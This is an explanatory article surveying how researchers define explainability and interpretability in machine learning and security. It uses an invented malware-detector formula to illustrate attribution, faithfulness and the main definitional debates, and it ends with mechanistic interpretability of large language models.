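# What explainability and interpretability mean in security and machine-learning research

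## What do explainability and interpretability refer to?

Explainability and interpretability refer to how well people can understand how an automated system works or why it produced a particular result. The terms are used mainly in machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs derive their rules from examples rather than having programmers write them. Computer security researchers also use the terms, because machine-learning programs help decide which files to block and which network connections to report. Technical standards bodies use them too.

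*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) describes a burst of work on explainability in expert systems more than three decades earlier, followed by a lull and then a revival under the name explainable artificial intelligence (XAI). *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes et al., 2022) links much of the recent interest to deep learning, which produces large models that people cannot easily follow. It also reports that many researchers treat "explainability" and "interpretability" as synonyms, while those who distinguish them disagree on the difference. The competing definitions draw on a few concepts, which can be illustrated with a very small model.

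### A model small enough to read

A machine-learning model is a procedure that turns an input into an output, such as a score or a label. Its features are the properties of the input used in the calculation, and its parameters are the numbers that determine how much each feature counts. During training, a program adjusts the parameters to make the model's outputs fit a set of known examples as closely as possible. The trained model consists of the final parameters and the rule for combining them.

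The malware detector below is an invention, and so are its numbers. It gives each phone app a score for how likely the app is to be malware, meaning software that someone wrote to do harm. Each of its three features is either present (1) or absent (0):

score = −1.0 + 2.0 × (sends text messages) + 1.5 × (contacts an unknown server) − 3.0 × (has a known publisher's signature)

The signature is a cryptographic mark that ties an app to its publisher. The detector flags any app that scores above 0. Its parameters are the weights 2.0, 1.5 and −3.0 and the constant −1.0, which is the score of an app with none of the three features.

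Two apps both send text messages and contact an unknown server. A known publisher signed only one of them.

| | Unsigned app | Signed app |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Sends text messages | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| Contacts an unknown server | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| Known publisher's signature | 0 | −3.0 |
| Score | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| Result | flagged | not flagged |

### Intrinsic interpretability and post hoc explanation

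Anyone who can add can repeat this calculation and get the same result. Researchers call a model intrinsically interpretable when a person can read and follow its own structure in this way. Molnar (2025) writes in *Methods Overview* that developers achieve this by training only models that are simple enough to read, such as short decision trees or linear regressions, which are weighted sums like the detector's.

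A neural network, by contrast, passes the input through many layers of multiplication and non-linear transformation. A single prediction can take millions of multiplications, too many for a person to follow. To find out why a network gave a certain result, people usually need a post hoc explanation, which comes from analysing the model after training. Some post hoc methods vary the input and record how the output changes, without looking inside the model. Others examine the model's parts, for example by finding the kinds of image that a single unit responds to most. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that most explanation techniques for large language models, the networks behind chatbots, are post hoc.

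Nauta and colleagues express the difference in notation. A model *f* takes an input *x* and gives an output *f(x)*, and an explanation method *e* produces an explanation of that output, *e(f(x))*. With an intrinsically interpretable model, *e* and *f* are the same, so the model serves as its own explanation. In the post hoc case they are separate, so they can disagree. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) warns that a post hoc explanation may not match the true reason for a prediction.

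In practice the boundary is less firm, partly because a model's size affects how readable it is. Marcinkevičs and Vogt (2020), in *Interpretability and Explainability*, repeat the researcher Zachary Lipton's observation that a linear model with a great many features is no more readable than a compact neural network. A detector with 30,000 weights would use the same arithmetic as the invented one, but nobody could keep all those weights in mind. Molnar would reserve the phrase "entirely interpretable" for the simplest models, if for any, though he points out that a reader can still make sense of single weights in a large regression.

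The label "inherently interpretable" can also be wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, treat it as a claim that someone has to verify. Their example is attention, a mechanism in language networks that gives some parts of a text more weight than others. Several researchers had taken these weights as a readable account of the network's decisions, but later studies cast doubt on that.

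### Local and global explanations

A local explanation concerns one output, and a global explanation concerns the model's behaviour in general. The detector's formula is global because it applies to any app submitted, while a statement of why the unsigned app scored 2.5 is local. Most of the XAI methods that Nauta and colleagues found in papers from 2014 to 2020 explain single predictions. Research on language models has the same emphasis, and *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* gives the practical reason that individual predictions are easier to inspect and check.

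Local and global explanations of the same feature can differ and both be correct. The signature has the largest weight in the detector, yet it contributed 0 to the score of the unsigned app. Global methods can also disagree with each other. Permutation importance, for example, shuffles a feature's values among many inputs and measures how much the model's error rises. If almost no apps in the test collection had a signature, shuffling would change very little, and the signature would appear unimportant despite its weight of −3.0.

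### Two explanations of one flagged app

Feature attribution is a form of local explanation that gives each feature a number for its contribution to one output. In a weighted sum, a feature's contribution is its value multiplied by its weight. The unsigned app gets 2.0 for the text messages, 1.5 for the unknown server and 0 for the signature. These contributions and the constant of −1.0 add up to its score of 2.5.

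Shapley values, another standard calculation, give a different answer about the signature. They divide a total fairly among the things that contributed to it, measuring each feature against its average effect in a reference collection. Molnar shows that for a linear model, this only requires subtracting the feature's average effect from its effect on the app's score. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 20% of the apps in the collection send text messages, 40% contact an unknown server and 50% have a known publisher's signature. The average effects are then 0.4, 0.6 and −1.5. The unsigned app therefore gets 1.6 for the text messages, 0.9 for the server and 1.5 for the absence of a signature. These add up to 4.0, the difference between the app's score of 2.5 and the collection's average score of −1.5.

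So the missing signature counts for nothing in the plain products and for almost as much as the text messages in the Shapley values. Both attributions are correct. The plain products show what went into the app's score, while the Shapley values show what sets the app apart from the average one. An analyst who receives only the numbers needs to know which method produced them.

A contrastive explanation answers the question "Why P rather than Q?", where P is what happened and Q is what somebody expected instead. For example, the detector flagged the unsigned app rather than letting it pass because no known publisher had signed it. A known publisher's signature would have lowered the app's score from 2.5 to −0.5, and the app would have passed. No other single change has this effect. The app would still score 0.5 without the text messages and 1.0 without the unknown server, so the detector would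 flag it in both cases.

Miller surveyed research on explanation in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, and argues from it that people's why-questions are contrastive even when they leave Q unspoken. He also found that people rarely expect a complete list of causes, and instead pick one or two under the influence of cognitive biases. Explaining the detector's decision also involves a choice, because the unsigned app would also have passed had it neither sent text messages nor contacted the server, and that answer is as true as the one about the signature. *Explainable AI* (2017) points out that contrastive questions can be easier to answer, since whoever answers needs to understand only the difference between the two cases, not every cause.

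A closely related type, the counterfactual explanation, describes a small change to the input that would have led to another output. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) notes that researchers often confuse the two. The difference is clear when a system chooses among several outcomes but blurs when there are only two. The detector can only flag an app or pass it, so the sentence about the signature is both kinds of explanation. That sentence describes the detector rather than the app, because a signature would have lowered the score without making a harmful app harmless.

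### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish between plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. Suppose an analyst is told instead that the detector flagged the unsigned app because the app sends messages to premium-rate numbers, as fraudulent apps often do. The analyst may well find this explanation convincing, but it is unfaithful because the detector has no feature for the type of number.

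A faithful explanation can also look absurd. If faulty training data had given text messages a weight of −2.0, a faithful explanation would list them as a point in an app's favour. The mistake would be in the model. An absurd explanation may also come from a fault in the explanation method, and Nauta and colleagues stress that nobody can tell whether the model or the method is at fault just by looking at the explanation.

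Jacovi and Goldberg think it is dangerous to confuse plausibility with faithfulness. They give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the judge takes the explanation for the model's actual process, a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst possible outcome. They conclude that human opinion should play no part in tests of faithfulness, because people who already understood the model would not need the explanation. They also argue that an explanation is not necessarily faithful just because users make better decisions with it. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its output is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions because sensible-looking highlights would accompany the correct outputs, although the highlights would have no connection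 with how the model works.

Researchers therefore rely on indirect tests. In an erasure test, they remove the features that an explanation ranks highest and check whether the decision changes. The invented detector shows how this test can mislead. The plain attribution for the unsigned app is exact, and it ranks text messages first. Removing them lowers the score from 2.5 to 0.5, which is still above 0, so the decision stays the same. A tester who looked only at the decision would mark down a faithful explanation, even though the score fell by 2.0, just as the attribution implies.

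Anyone can check an explanation of the detector against its formula, but a large neural network has no readable formula to check against. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that no explanation of such a model will be strictly faithful, because an explanation is an approximation and loses information. They ask researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness instead. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, because the available tests rest on different assumptions and their results can vary between tasks and models.

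### Four things that a definition may describe

A definition of explainability or interpretability may describe only the detector, only the explanations of its output, only the analyst who reads them, or something else.

The term may describe the model. Readability in this sense depends on the model's structure, so the hypothetical detector would be readable even if nobody asked why it flagged an app.

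The term may describe the account that someone gives of the model or its output, such as an attribution or a contrastive sentence. Such an account can exist for a model that no person could read, and can be missing for one that people can read.

A definition may instead concern what the recipient of an explanation understands. Miller distinguishes an explanation as a product from the social process in which one person passes knowledge to another. *Explainability as a Requirement for Hardware* (2023) summarises models of explainability that make a similar division: a method supplies information, the information helps a stakeholder understand the system, and that understanding serves a further aim such as safety or security. A stakeholder is any person or group that affects the system or is affected by it. Stakeholders can receive the information without understanding the system. For example,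 a malware analyst immediately understands the statement that the app would have passed if a known publisher had signed it. A phone owner who has never heard of app signatures may learn nothing from it, even though the model and the explanation are the same.

Finally, a definition may concern the record that a system keeps of an action. In its specification *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Explicability and transparency of AI processing* (2025), ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications, prefers the word "explicability" and treats it as a property of an action. ETSI recommends that the record of each logged event include the time, the software versions, the hardware and the data involved. It also wants it to be clear who is responsible for dealing with the consequences. If retraining changes the detector's signature weight from −3.0 to −1.5, the signed app that passed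 with −0.5 now scores 1.0, and the current formula no longer explains the earlier decision. An investigator would need the record to find out which version let the app through, though the record might still mean nothing to the phone's owner.

Most disputes over the two words turn on which of these the speaker means: the model, the account, the recipient's understanding or the record.

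## What do machine-learning researchers mean by the two words?

Machine-learning researchers seldom use either word for the record a system keeps, but what they do mean is often unclear. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) observed that authors often called a model interpretable without defining the term. He reasoned that either everyone agreed on an unwritten definition or the term was ill-defined. He compared the reasons authors gave for wanting interpretability with the properties they expected to provide it, and concluded that the term was ill-defined and covered several distinct ideas.

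### Understanding how a model works

Lipton sorts these ideas into transparency, which concerns how the model works, and post hoc interpretability, which concerns what else people can learn from the model. He uses "transparency" to mean an understanding of the model's mechanism, and divides it into simulatability, decomposability and algorithmic transparency. AI standards instead use the word to mean communicating appropriate information about a system to those concerned.

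Simulatability means that a person can take the input and parameters of a whole model and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. Lipton admits that "reasonable" is subjective, and notes that a model's size can grow much faster than the work needed for one prediction. A decision tree, for example, sends each case through a series of yes-or-no tests. A full tree with ten levels contains 1,023 tests, but any one case passes through only ten, so an analyst could follow a single decision without grasping the whole tree.

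Decomposability requires each part of a model, including every input, parameter and calculation, to have an intuitive meaning. This rules out models with anonymous or heavily engineered features. Even a clearly labelled weight can mislead, because its value depends on which other features the model has. In Lipton's example, a model of flu risk may give vaccination a positive or negative weight depending on whether it also includes old age, infancy and immunodeficiency. If vulnerable people are more likely both to get vaccinated and to fall ill, a model without those features may make the vaccine look harmful.

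Algorithmic transparency applies to training. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model will reach a unique solution, even on new data. Lipton found no such guarantee for deep learning as of 2016. Its training procedures worked well, but researchers did not understand why.

A model can have one of these properties without the others, as some variants of the invented malware detector show:

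| Detector | Simulatability | Decomposability | Algorithmic transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of three named features | yes | yes | yes |
| Weighted sum of 30,000 named features | no | yes | yes |
| Weighted sum of three features labelled only with codes | yes | no | yes |
| Deep neural network that reads the app's code | no | inputs at most | no |

Lipton rejects the common claim that linear models are always more interpretable than deep networks. To match a network's accuracy, a linear model often needs heavily engineered features and so loses decomposability. A network can work on almost raw data, so at least its inputs remain meaningful.

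Later papers keep Lipton's terms but change their meanings. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) both apply algorithmic transparency to how a model gets from input to output instead of how it is trained. The 2020 review gives the example of a classifier that finds the most similar known case and copies its label. In a 2019 survey also titled *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, Arrieta and colleagues turn the three properties into levels, so that every simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. But under Lipton's definitions, the detector with coded features would be simulatable without being decomposable, since anyone can do the sum without knowing what the codes stand for.

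In Lipton's account, post hoc interpretability includes written reasons, visualisations, local explanations and comparisons with similar cases. He thinks people are interpretable only in this sense. Nobody can trace the processes in a doctor's brain that led to a diagnosis, but the doctor can still give reasons or point to earlier patients. Post hoc methods let developers explain an opaque model without giving up its accuracy. However, developers who tune explanations to satisfy people may end up, deliberately or not, with plausible but misleading ones. Lipton compares this with college admissions, where praise for an applicant's "leadership" or "originality" has often disguised racial or gender discrimination.

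In "The Mythos of Model Interpretability", Zachary Lipton asks authors to commit to a specific definition whenever they make a claim about interpretability. They can show directly that a model is transparent. For a post hoc method, they should state an objective and give evidence that the method achieves it.

### Presenting a model in terms that people understand

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defines interpretability as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human". This covers both readable models and post hoc explanations, because it depends on what the human receives, whatever its source. It excludes a model that nobody can put into understandable terms, however accurate. The definition does not mention faithfulness, so on a literal reading a clear but false account of a model would qualify. Doshi-Velez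 and Kim are unlikely to have intended this, since they want people to use explanations to check whether a system's reasoning is sound.

They concede that a formal definition of explanation remains elusive, and propose using experiments to settle what their own definition leaves open. They complain that much of the existing work relied on "you'll know it when you see it". Researchers would declare a class of models interpretable, such as linear models with few non-zero weights, then look for the best model in that class. This gave them no way to tell whether a model that uses few features is more or less interpretable than one that relies on a few typical examples.

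Doshi-Velez and Kim describe three levels of evaluation:

- **Application-grounded evaluation** puts experts to work on a real task. Doctors might make diagnoses with the help of a system's explanations, while the researchers measure whether they catch more errors. Explanations written by other people serve as a baseline.
- **Human-grounded evaluation** uses simplified tasks that lay people can do. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output for a given input, or say what would have to change for the output to change.
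- **Functionally grounded evaluation** involves no people. Researchers use a proxy, such as the number of non-zero weights, which makes sense only if earlier experiments have shown that the proxy tracks human understanding.

Evaluations at different levels could give different results for the invented detector. Lay participants who could see its weights would probably predict its decisions correctly, since this takes only addition, but malware analysts with the same weights might catch no more malware than before. Experiments with people also do not solve the problem Jacovi and Goldberg raised, which is that explanations can improve decisions without matching the model's process.

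Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that not every system needs to be interpretable. They exempt systems whose mistakes have no significant consequences and those that people have studied and tested well enough to trust. Their examples include postal-code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance. Other systems need to be interpretable because people have specified the problem incompletely. Incompleteness differs from uncertainty. Engineers can calculate how uncertain a missile's estimated position is, but nobody can calculate the effect of a consideration that is missing from the specification. For example, a clinical system might aim to control cholesterol without accounting for whether patients will keep to the treatment. The specification may also lack a notion of fairness that is too abstract to program, or a full list of the situations in which a complex system could fail.

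### Learning about the world from a model

*Interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) describes a case that fits this account. Researchers trained a model on the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients to predict who was likely to die. The model learned that asthma lowered the risk. Asthma patients in the data had died less often because hospitals had given them aggressive care. A hospital that used the predictions to decide whom to admit first would have given these patients low priority. Testing the model's accuracy on more records from the same hospitals could not have revealed the problem, since those records would contain the same pattern. The researchers found it because they could inspect the effect of each feature separately.

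The discovery was about hospital care as much as the model, and Murdoch and colleagues build their definition around discoveries like this. They define interpretable machine learning as the use of models to extract relevant knowledge about relationships in data. Knowledge is relevant if it gives a particular audience insight into the problem they want to understand. For example, a doctor diagnosing one patient needs different information from an engineer checking an image classifier for racial discrimination.

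The model may misrepresent the data, which is a failure of predictive accuracy, or the interpretation may misrepresent the model, which is a failure of descriptive accuracy. Descriptive accuracy is close to what Jacovi and Goldberg call faithfulness. Murdoch and colleagues count both readable models and post hoc methods as ways to interpret a model, but what a person learns from either is untrustworthy if the model fits the data badly. Suppose the weight of −3.0 in the invented detector came from a few unusual training examples. The formula would still be easy to read, and a description of it could be exact, but an analyst would learn nothing reliable about signatures and malware from it.

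People may also draw opposite conclusions about the world from a model they can read. Murdoch and colleagues cite the lawsuit over Harvard University's admissions, in which experts used logistic regression, a weighted sum converted into a probability. Harvard's own research office had found a weight of −0.418 for Asian applicants who were not from low-income families, which suggested that being Asian reduced the chance of admission. When an expert for the university added other variables, the effect was no longer statistically significant. Murdoch and colleagues consider the analyses on both sides flawed, because such weights can at best establish an association, not a cause.

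### Interpretable models and explained models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, is concerned with how the model works, not how the world works, and she distinguishes between the two words. She argues that interpretability has no all-purpose definition because it depends on the field. Usually, an interpretable model is one whose developers have constrained its form to make it useful to someone or consistent with what experts know about the subject. They might limit the number of features, or require a predicted risk to rise whenever a certain danger rises. She says researchers most commonly use "explanation" to mean a separate model built to reproduce most of an existing model's behaviour. Other researchers call this a surrogate model.

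One of Rudin's examples turns a limit on size into part of the training objective. The program looks for the list of if-then rules that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

where λ is the amount of error that the developers will accept to have one rule fewer. If λ is 0.01, a rule stays in the list only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. A program called CORELS used this objective to produce three rules that predict from age, sex and past offences whether a person will be arrested within two years. Rudin reported in 2018 that the rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial risk score with more than 130 factors, on data from one Florida county. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's terms, the number of rules is a proxy. A short list is probably easier to follow, but only a test with judges or lawyers could show that they understand it.

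Rudin calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to understand or if its owner keeps it secret. The first kind is an opaque box, and publishing it would not make it understandable. The second kind is a closed box, such as COMPAS. Rudin says COMPAS's documentation indicates that people could interpret the model if its owner published it.

Some people defend secrecy because it stops outsiders from manipulating a score. Rudin replies that a score open to manipulation was probably badly designed, since a good credit score should improve only when a person becomes more creditworthy. The invented detector is badly designed by that standard, because a malware author who knew the formula could steal a publisher's signature and lower an app's score by 3.0 without making the app less harmful.

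Rudin also calls it a myth that interpretability necessarily reduces accuracy, but Murdoch and colleagues write that constraining a model's form can lower its accuracy on complex data. They disagree less than they seem to, because Rudin's claim is mainly about structured data with meaningful features, such as a criminal record, while Murdoch and colleagues expect the trade-off in work such as image analysis. The 2025 survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* also finds simple models competitive on simpler problems. *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing* (2025) cites a 2023 comparison in which interpretable models predicted reoffending as well as opaque ones did.

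### Must an explanation be wrong?

"Explanations must be wrong," Rudin writes. If an explanation matched the original model completely, people could use it instead of the model. Any explanation worth keeping alongside the model must therefore differ from it somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and a user who cannot tell which cases these are has no reason to trust it in any given case.

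A surrogate can give the same outputs as the original model while relying on different features. Suppose that all the signed apps in a collection, and none of the unsigned ones, came from one official store. A surrogate that used the store instead of the signature could reproduce every decision the invented detector made on that collection, although the detector has no feature for the store. Rudin makes the same objection to an analysis of COMPAS by ProPublica, a news organisation. ProPublica built a linear model of the scores that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin thinks COMPAS may well not depend on race, except through race's correlation with age and criminal history. She would rather call surrogate models "summaries of predictions" than explanations.

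This argument works against surrogates, but many post hoc methods do not use one. Hall, Gill and Schmidt (2019), in *Proposed Guidelines for the Responsible Use of Explainable Machine Learning*, note that several common techniques, including a way of computing Shapley values, operate directly on the trained model. Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, add that a counterfactual explanation can be true of a model even though a separate algorithm produced it. If the claim is that the unsigned app would have passed with a known publisher's signature, anyone can check it by running the detector again with that one change, even if the detector is a neural network that nobody can read. The claim does not equal the detector because it covers only one app, but this makes it incomplete rather than wrong.

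Rudin also objects to incomplete explanations. One example is a saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that most influenced a network's output. She shows two such maps for a photograph of a dog, one giving the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute". They look almost identical, so they cannot explain why the network would choose either label. She thinks counterfactuals are also insufficient for serious decisions, because a judge may need to weigh facts that the model lacks, such as an unusually grave crime.

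This objection is more modest than the claim that explanations must be wrong, and critics have to make it separately for each method. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) similarly accepts that post hoc methods can succeed in principle, but argues that nothing guarantees that they will, because standard training optimises a model only for prediction.

Sokol and Vogt also question the other half of Rudin's division. They call a very large decision tree transparent but not interpretable, because every step is visible but nobody can take in the whole. A program can extract a few short rules from the tree, and these are true to it because they come from its own structure. The rules are post hoc because they are extracted after the tree is built, but they lack the fault that Rudin finds in post hoc explanations. Sokol and Vogt think it more useful to ask whether the information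 comes from the model itself or from a separate one. People may still misread information that comes from the model itself. Sokol and Vogt cite a study in which participants looking at a drawing of a decision tree tended to pick the top feature as the most important, which is not necessarily correct.

Another reply, *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025), accepts that post hoc explanations only approximate the model's reasoning but defends them as useful. Hatherley et al. note that people rely on human experts whose stated reasons often do not match how they reached their judgements. They cite a study of chest X-rays in which teams of radiologists and AI identified lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately with saliency masks than with the opaque system alone. They also report evidence against their position, including a study in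 which some explanations made people more inclined to follow a system uncritically. They conclude that explanations help under some conditions, which researchers do not yet understand well.

Hatherley and colleagues also cite an experiment in which post hoc explanations made users better at predicting how a model's output would change with its input. This is evidence of interpretability by Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition, because people understood the model better, but by Rudin's definition the explanations made the model no more interpretable.

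### Using a readable model and an explanation together

In *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, Leblanc (2023) distinguishes interpretability from explainability but denies that developers have to choose between them. He defines interpretability as the degree to which a given person can understand a model's decisions from the model alone, and explainability as the methods that present otherwise hidden information about those decisions. He argues that researchers treat the two as substitutes, so they either build explanations for opaque models or build readable models and ignore the tools for explaining them.

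A readable model does not contain everything people want to know. Leblanc illustrates this with Anscombe's quartet, four small data sets that look completely different on a graph but produce almost the same regression line. Someone who has only the line cannot tell which data set produced it. Someone reading an explanation of an opaque model has a different problem, because they must either trust the explanation or compare it with others that have the same weakness.

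The invented detector supports Leblanc's case. The Shapley value of 1.5 for the unsigned app's missing signature depended on half the apps in the reference collection having one. The formula doesn't include that proportion, so the explanation adds information. The formula lets an analyst verify the calculation, which would be much harder with a large neural network. Leblanc accepts Rudin's claim that explanations are always wrong, and argues only that they are less wrong for simple models. He concedes more than he needs to, because the attributions for the detector are exact.

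His paper argues a position and reports no experiments. He cites a study in which different measures of feature importance disagreed less as the number of features fell, and he calls for tests of whether the combination makes systems fairer or more robust. Hall and colleagues had already recommended the combination in 2019, suggesting that developers train a single decision tree and then compute Shapley values for each prediction. They still advised readable models for decisions that alter people's lives, so neither paper gives much support to explaining an opaque model instead of replacing it.

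### Synonyms, whole and part, and opposites

Doshi-Velez and Kim define interpretability as an ability to explain, which makes the two words near-synonyms. Other authors distinguish the two. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026) defines interpretability as "how well a human can understand the internal mechanics of a model", and reserves explainability for reasons given afterwards for a specific output. It describes its own system as not fully interpretable at the level of its parameters, though the system provides justifications for its decisions.

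That would make the system explainable without being fully interpretable. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026), which appeared a month earlier, states that, in general, no models are explainable but not interpretable. In its usage, people can explain a model only through structures they can already interpret, so explainable models are a subset of interpretable ones. It also applies "intrinsic" and "post hoc" to both words, whereas Rudin's division assigns one to each. The two papers need not disagree about any actual system, because a written justification for one output counts as explainability in the later paper but would not be enough in the physics paper.

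Participants in the interview study *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) instead regarded explainability as the broader term, and 7 of the 15 were content to use the words interchangeably. In *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), Rudin and colleagues deny that either contains the other. They insist that interpretable machine learning is not a subset of explainable AI, which grew out of attempts to approximate opaque models. Many different models often fit the same data about equally well, so they would search among those for a readable one. According to *NEWRON* (2021), Arrieta and colleagues treat interpretability as a passive feature of a model and explainability as an active one that includes anything done to clarify the model's workings.

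In *GFGE* (October 2026), Zhong still found usage divided. The confusion also affects counts of papers on each topic. Leblanc counted papers by searching for each word in titles and abstracts, but warned that authors often write "interpretability" for what he calls explainability, and never the reverse. His count for interpretability therefore includes an unknown number of papers about explaining opaque models.

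## What does interpretability mean in research on large language models?

Researchers who study large language models often use "interpretability" to mean the study of a network's internal computations. They examine its weights, which are set during training, and its activations, the numbers its layers compute for a particular input. From these they try to work out which computations produce the model's behaviour. This is usually called mechanistic interpretability, though much AI safety work just calls it "interpretability". The term still concerns the model itself, as it did for Lipton and Rudin, but nobody expects the model to be readable without this kind of analysis. Language models also write out reasons for their answers, and researchers disagree about whether that text makes a model interpretable.

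### A name with four meanings

Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, trace the term "mechanistic interpretability" to Chris Olah, who first used it publicly in 2020 in a series of posts by researchers at the AI company OpenAI. Most interpretability research at the time concerned image classifiers and relied on saliency maps, which other researchers had begun to doubt. Olah wanted to distinguish this work from his own search, with colleagues, for circuits, which are groups of connected components that together carry out a task. Some of these researchers later moved to Anthropic, another AI company, and in 2021 compared the work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code, which is much like what malware analysts do with a suspicious file.

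Saphra and Wiegreffe find four meanings of "mechanistic interpretability". The narrow technical meaning covers only research that identifies causal mechanisms inside a network. In one such mechanism, some components locate an earlier "A" and others retrieve the letter that followed it, so a model that has read "ABABA" can predict "B". The broad technical meaning covers any description of a model's internals, whether or not anyone has tested for causation. The narrow cultural meaning refers to the work of a particular community, whatever its methods. The broad cultural meaning covers all interpretability research, especially on language models.

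Three invented studies show how the meanings diverge:

| Study | Narrow technical | Broad technical | Narrow cultural | Broad cultural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-processing researchers alter an activation and measure the effect on the output | yes | yes | no | yes |
| AI safety researchers list the inputs that activate a neuron, without a causal test | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Language-processing researchers test a model's answers without looking inside | no | no | no | yes |

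Some researchers want an even stricter technical definition that would require a complete causal path from input to output. The "ABABA" mechanism would not meet it, because it does not explain how the model recognises a repeating pattern. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that few people have adopted this definition.

The cultural meanings come from a split between two communities. Language-processing researchers were publishing analyses of neural networks by 2016 and had a workshop on the subject by 2018. The people who brought Olah's approach to language models mostly came from outside that field. Many feared that such models could threaten humanity's survival and hoped that understanding them better would reduce the danger. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their results on forums, chat servers and at invitation-only workshops, and some opposed formal publication because they thought it would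 speed up the development of dangerous capabilities. Many language-processing researchers therefore did not know about this work. When it began to appear at academic conferences, they complained that it reinvented their methods. Olah's approach had been new in computer vision, but in language processing it continued existing work.

By then the technical boundary had blurred. In a popular 2022 guide, Neel Nanda, a leading figure in the newer community, wrote that mechanistic work "feels distinct" in its culture and research taste. He counted activation patching, which replaces some of a network's activations to see how the output changes, as mechanistic, but not the paper he credited with the technique. Language-processing researchers later adopted the label too, and Saphra and Wiegreffe suggest they did so partly because it appealed to students and funders. Saphra's earlier work belongs to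 the language-processing side, and much of the evidence for the quarrel comes from social media posts. Saphra and Wiegreffe's technical distinction does not depend on this history, since anyone can check whether a study tested a cause without knowing who wrote it.

### What the field sets out to explain

In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) acknowledge the inconsistent usage and define mechanistic interpretability in a technical sense, as research into the mechanisms behind generalisation, a network's ability to handle inputs it did not meet in training. They distinguish it from two other lines of interpretability research. One is building models that people can read from the start. The other, which includes most feature attribution, is explaining why a model made a particular decision. Mechanistic interpretability instead studies how a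 model solves a whole class of problems.

They also define understanding a network's decision-making as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict what the network will do, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical aim, such as controlling it. Unlike Doshi-Velez and Kim's wording, this definition rules out a clear but false account, because predictions based on it would be wrong.

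Sharkey and colleagues describe two ways of working. In reverse engineering, researchers break the network into parts, propose a function for each part and then test the proposals. In concept-based interpretability, they start with a human concept and look for whatever in the network corresponds to it. The second approach can fail because networks may not use human concepts. For example, one small network learned to do modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, with Fourier transforms. Researchers recognised this method only in retrospect, and a search for the carrying of digits would have found nothing. Reverse engineering is difficult because the obvious parts of a network are not the useful ones to study. A single neuron, for example, often responds to several unrelated things.

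*Open Problems* includes both approaches in the field, while *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) excludes concept-based work. Its definition requires explanations to be falsifiable and to follow the causal process from end to end, among other conditions.

### Changing a spider into an ant

A paper that Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published in July 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, shows what researchers in this field offer as an interpretation. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and at each layer it holds a long list of numbers, a vector, for every token. The paper introduces a method called the Jacobian lens, which translates such a vector into words. To build it, Gurnee and colleagues calculated how a small change to the vector at a given layer would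 alter the model's final layer, both at that token and at later ones. They averaged the results over a thousand prompts to get a matrix J for each layer. The lens is then

lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

where h is the vector, norm rescales it, W is the model's own table for turning final-layer vectors into word scores, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The top words are those that the vector would, on average across contexts, make the model more likely to say.

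One prompt is a question about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The researchers claim that the model reaches its answer through an unspoken representation of "spider". The lens did show "spider" at intermediate layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. That alone would not prove the claim, since a network can represent something without using it. The researchers therefore measured how much of the "spider" direction and how much of the "ant" direction the vector contained, swapped the two amounts and left the rest of the vector unchanged. The model's top answer changed from 8 to 6.

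They repeated the experiment on 50 such two-step questions, each time swapping in a random alternative of the same kind. The answer that matched the swap ranked first in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Under the sense of understanding that Sharkey and colleagues propose, these figures measure how well knowledge of the mechanism predicts behaviour.

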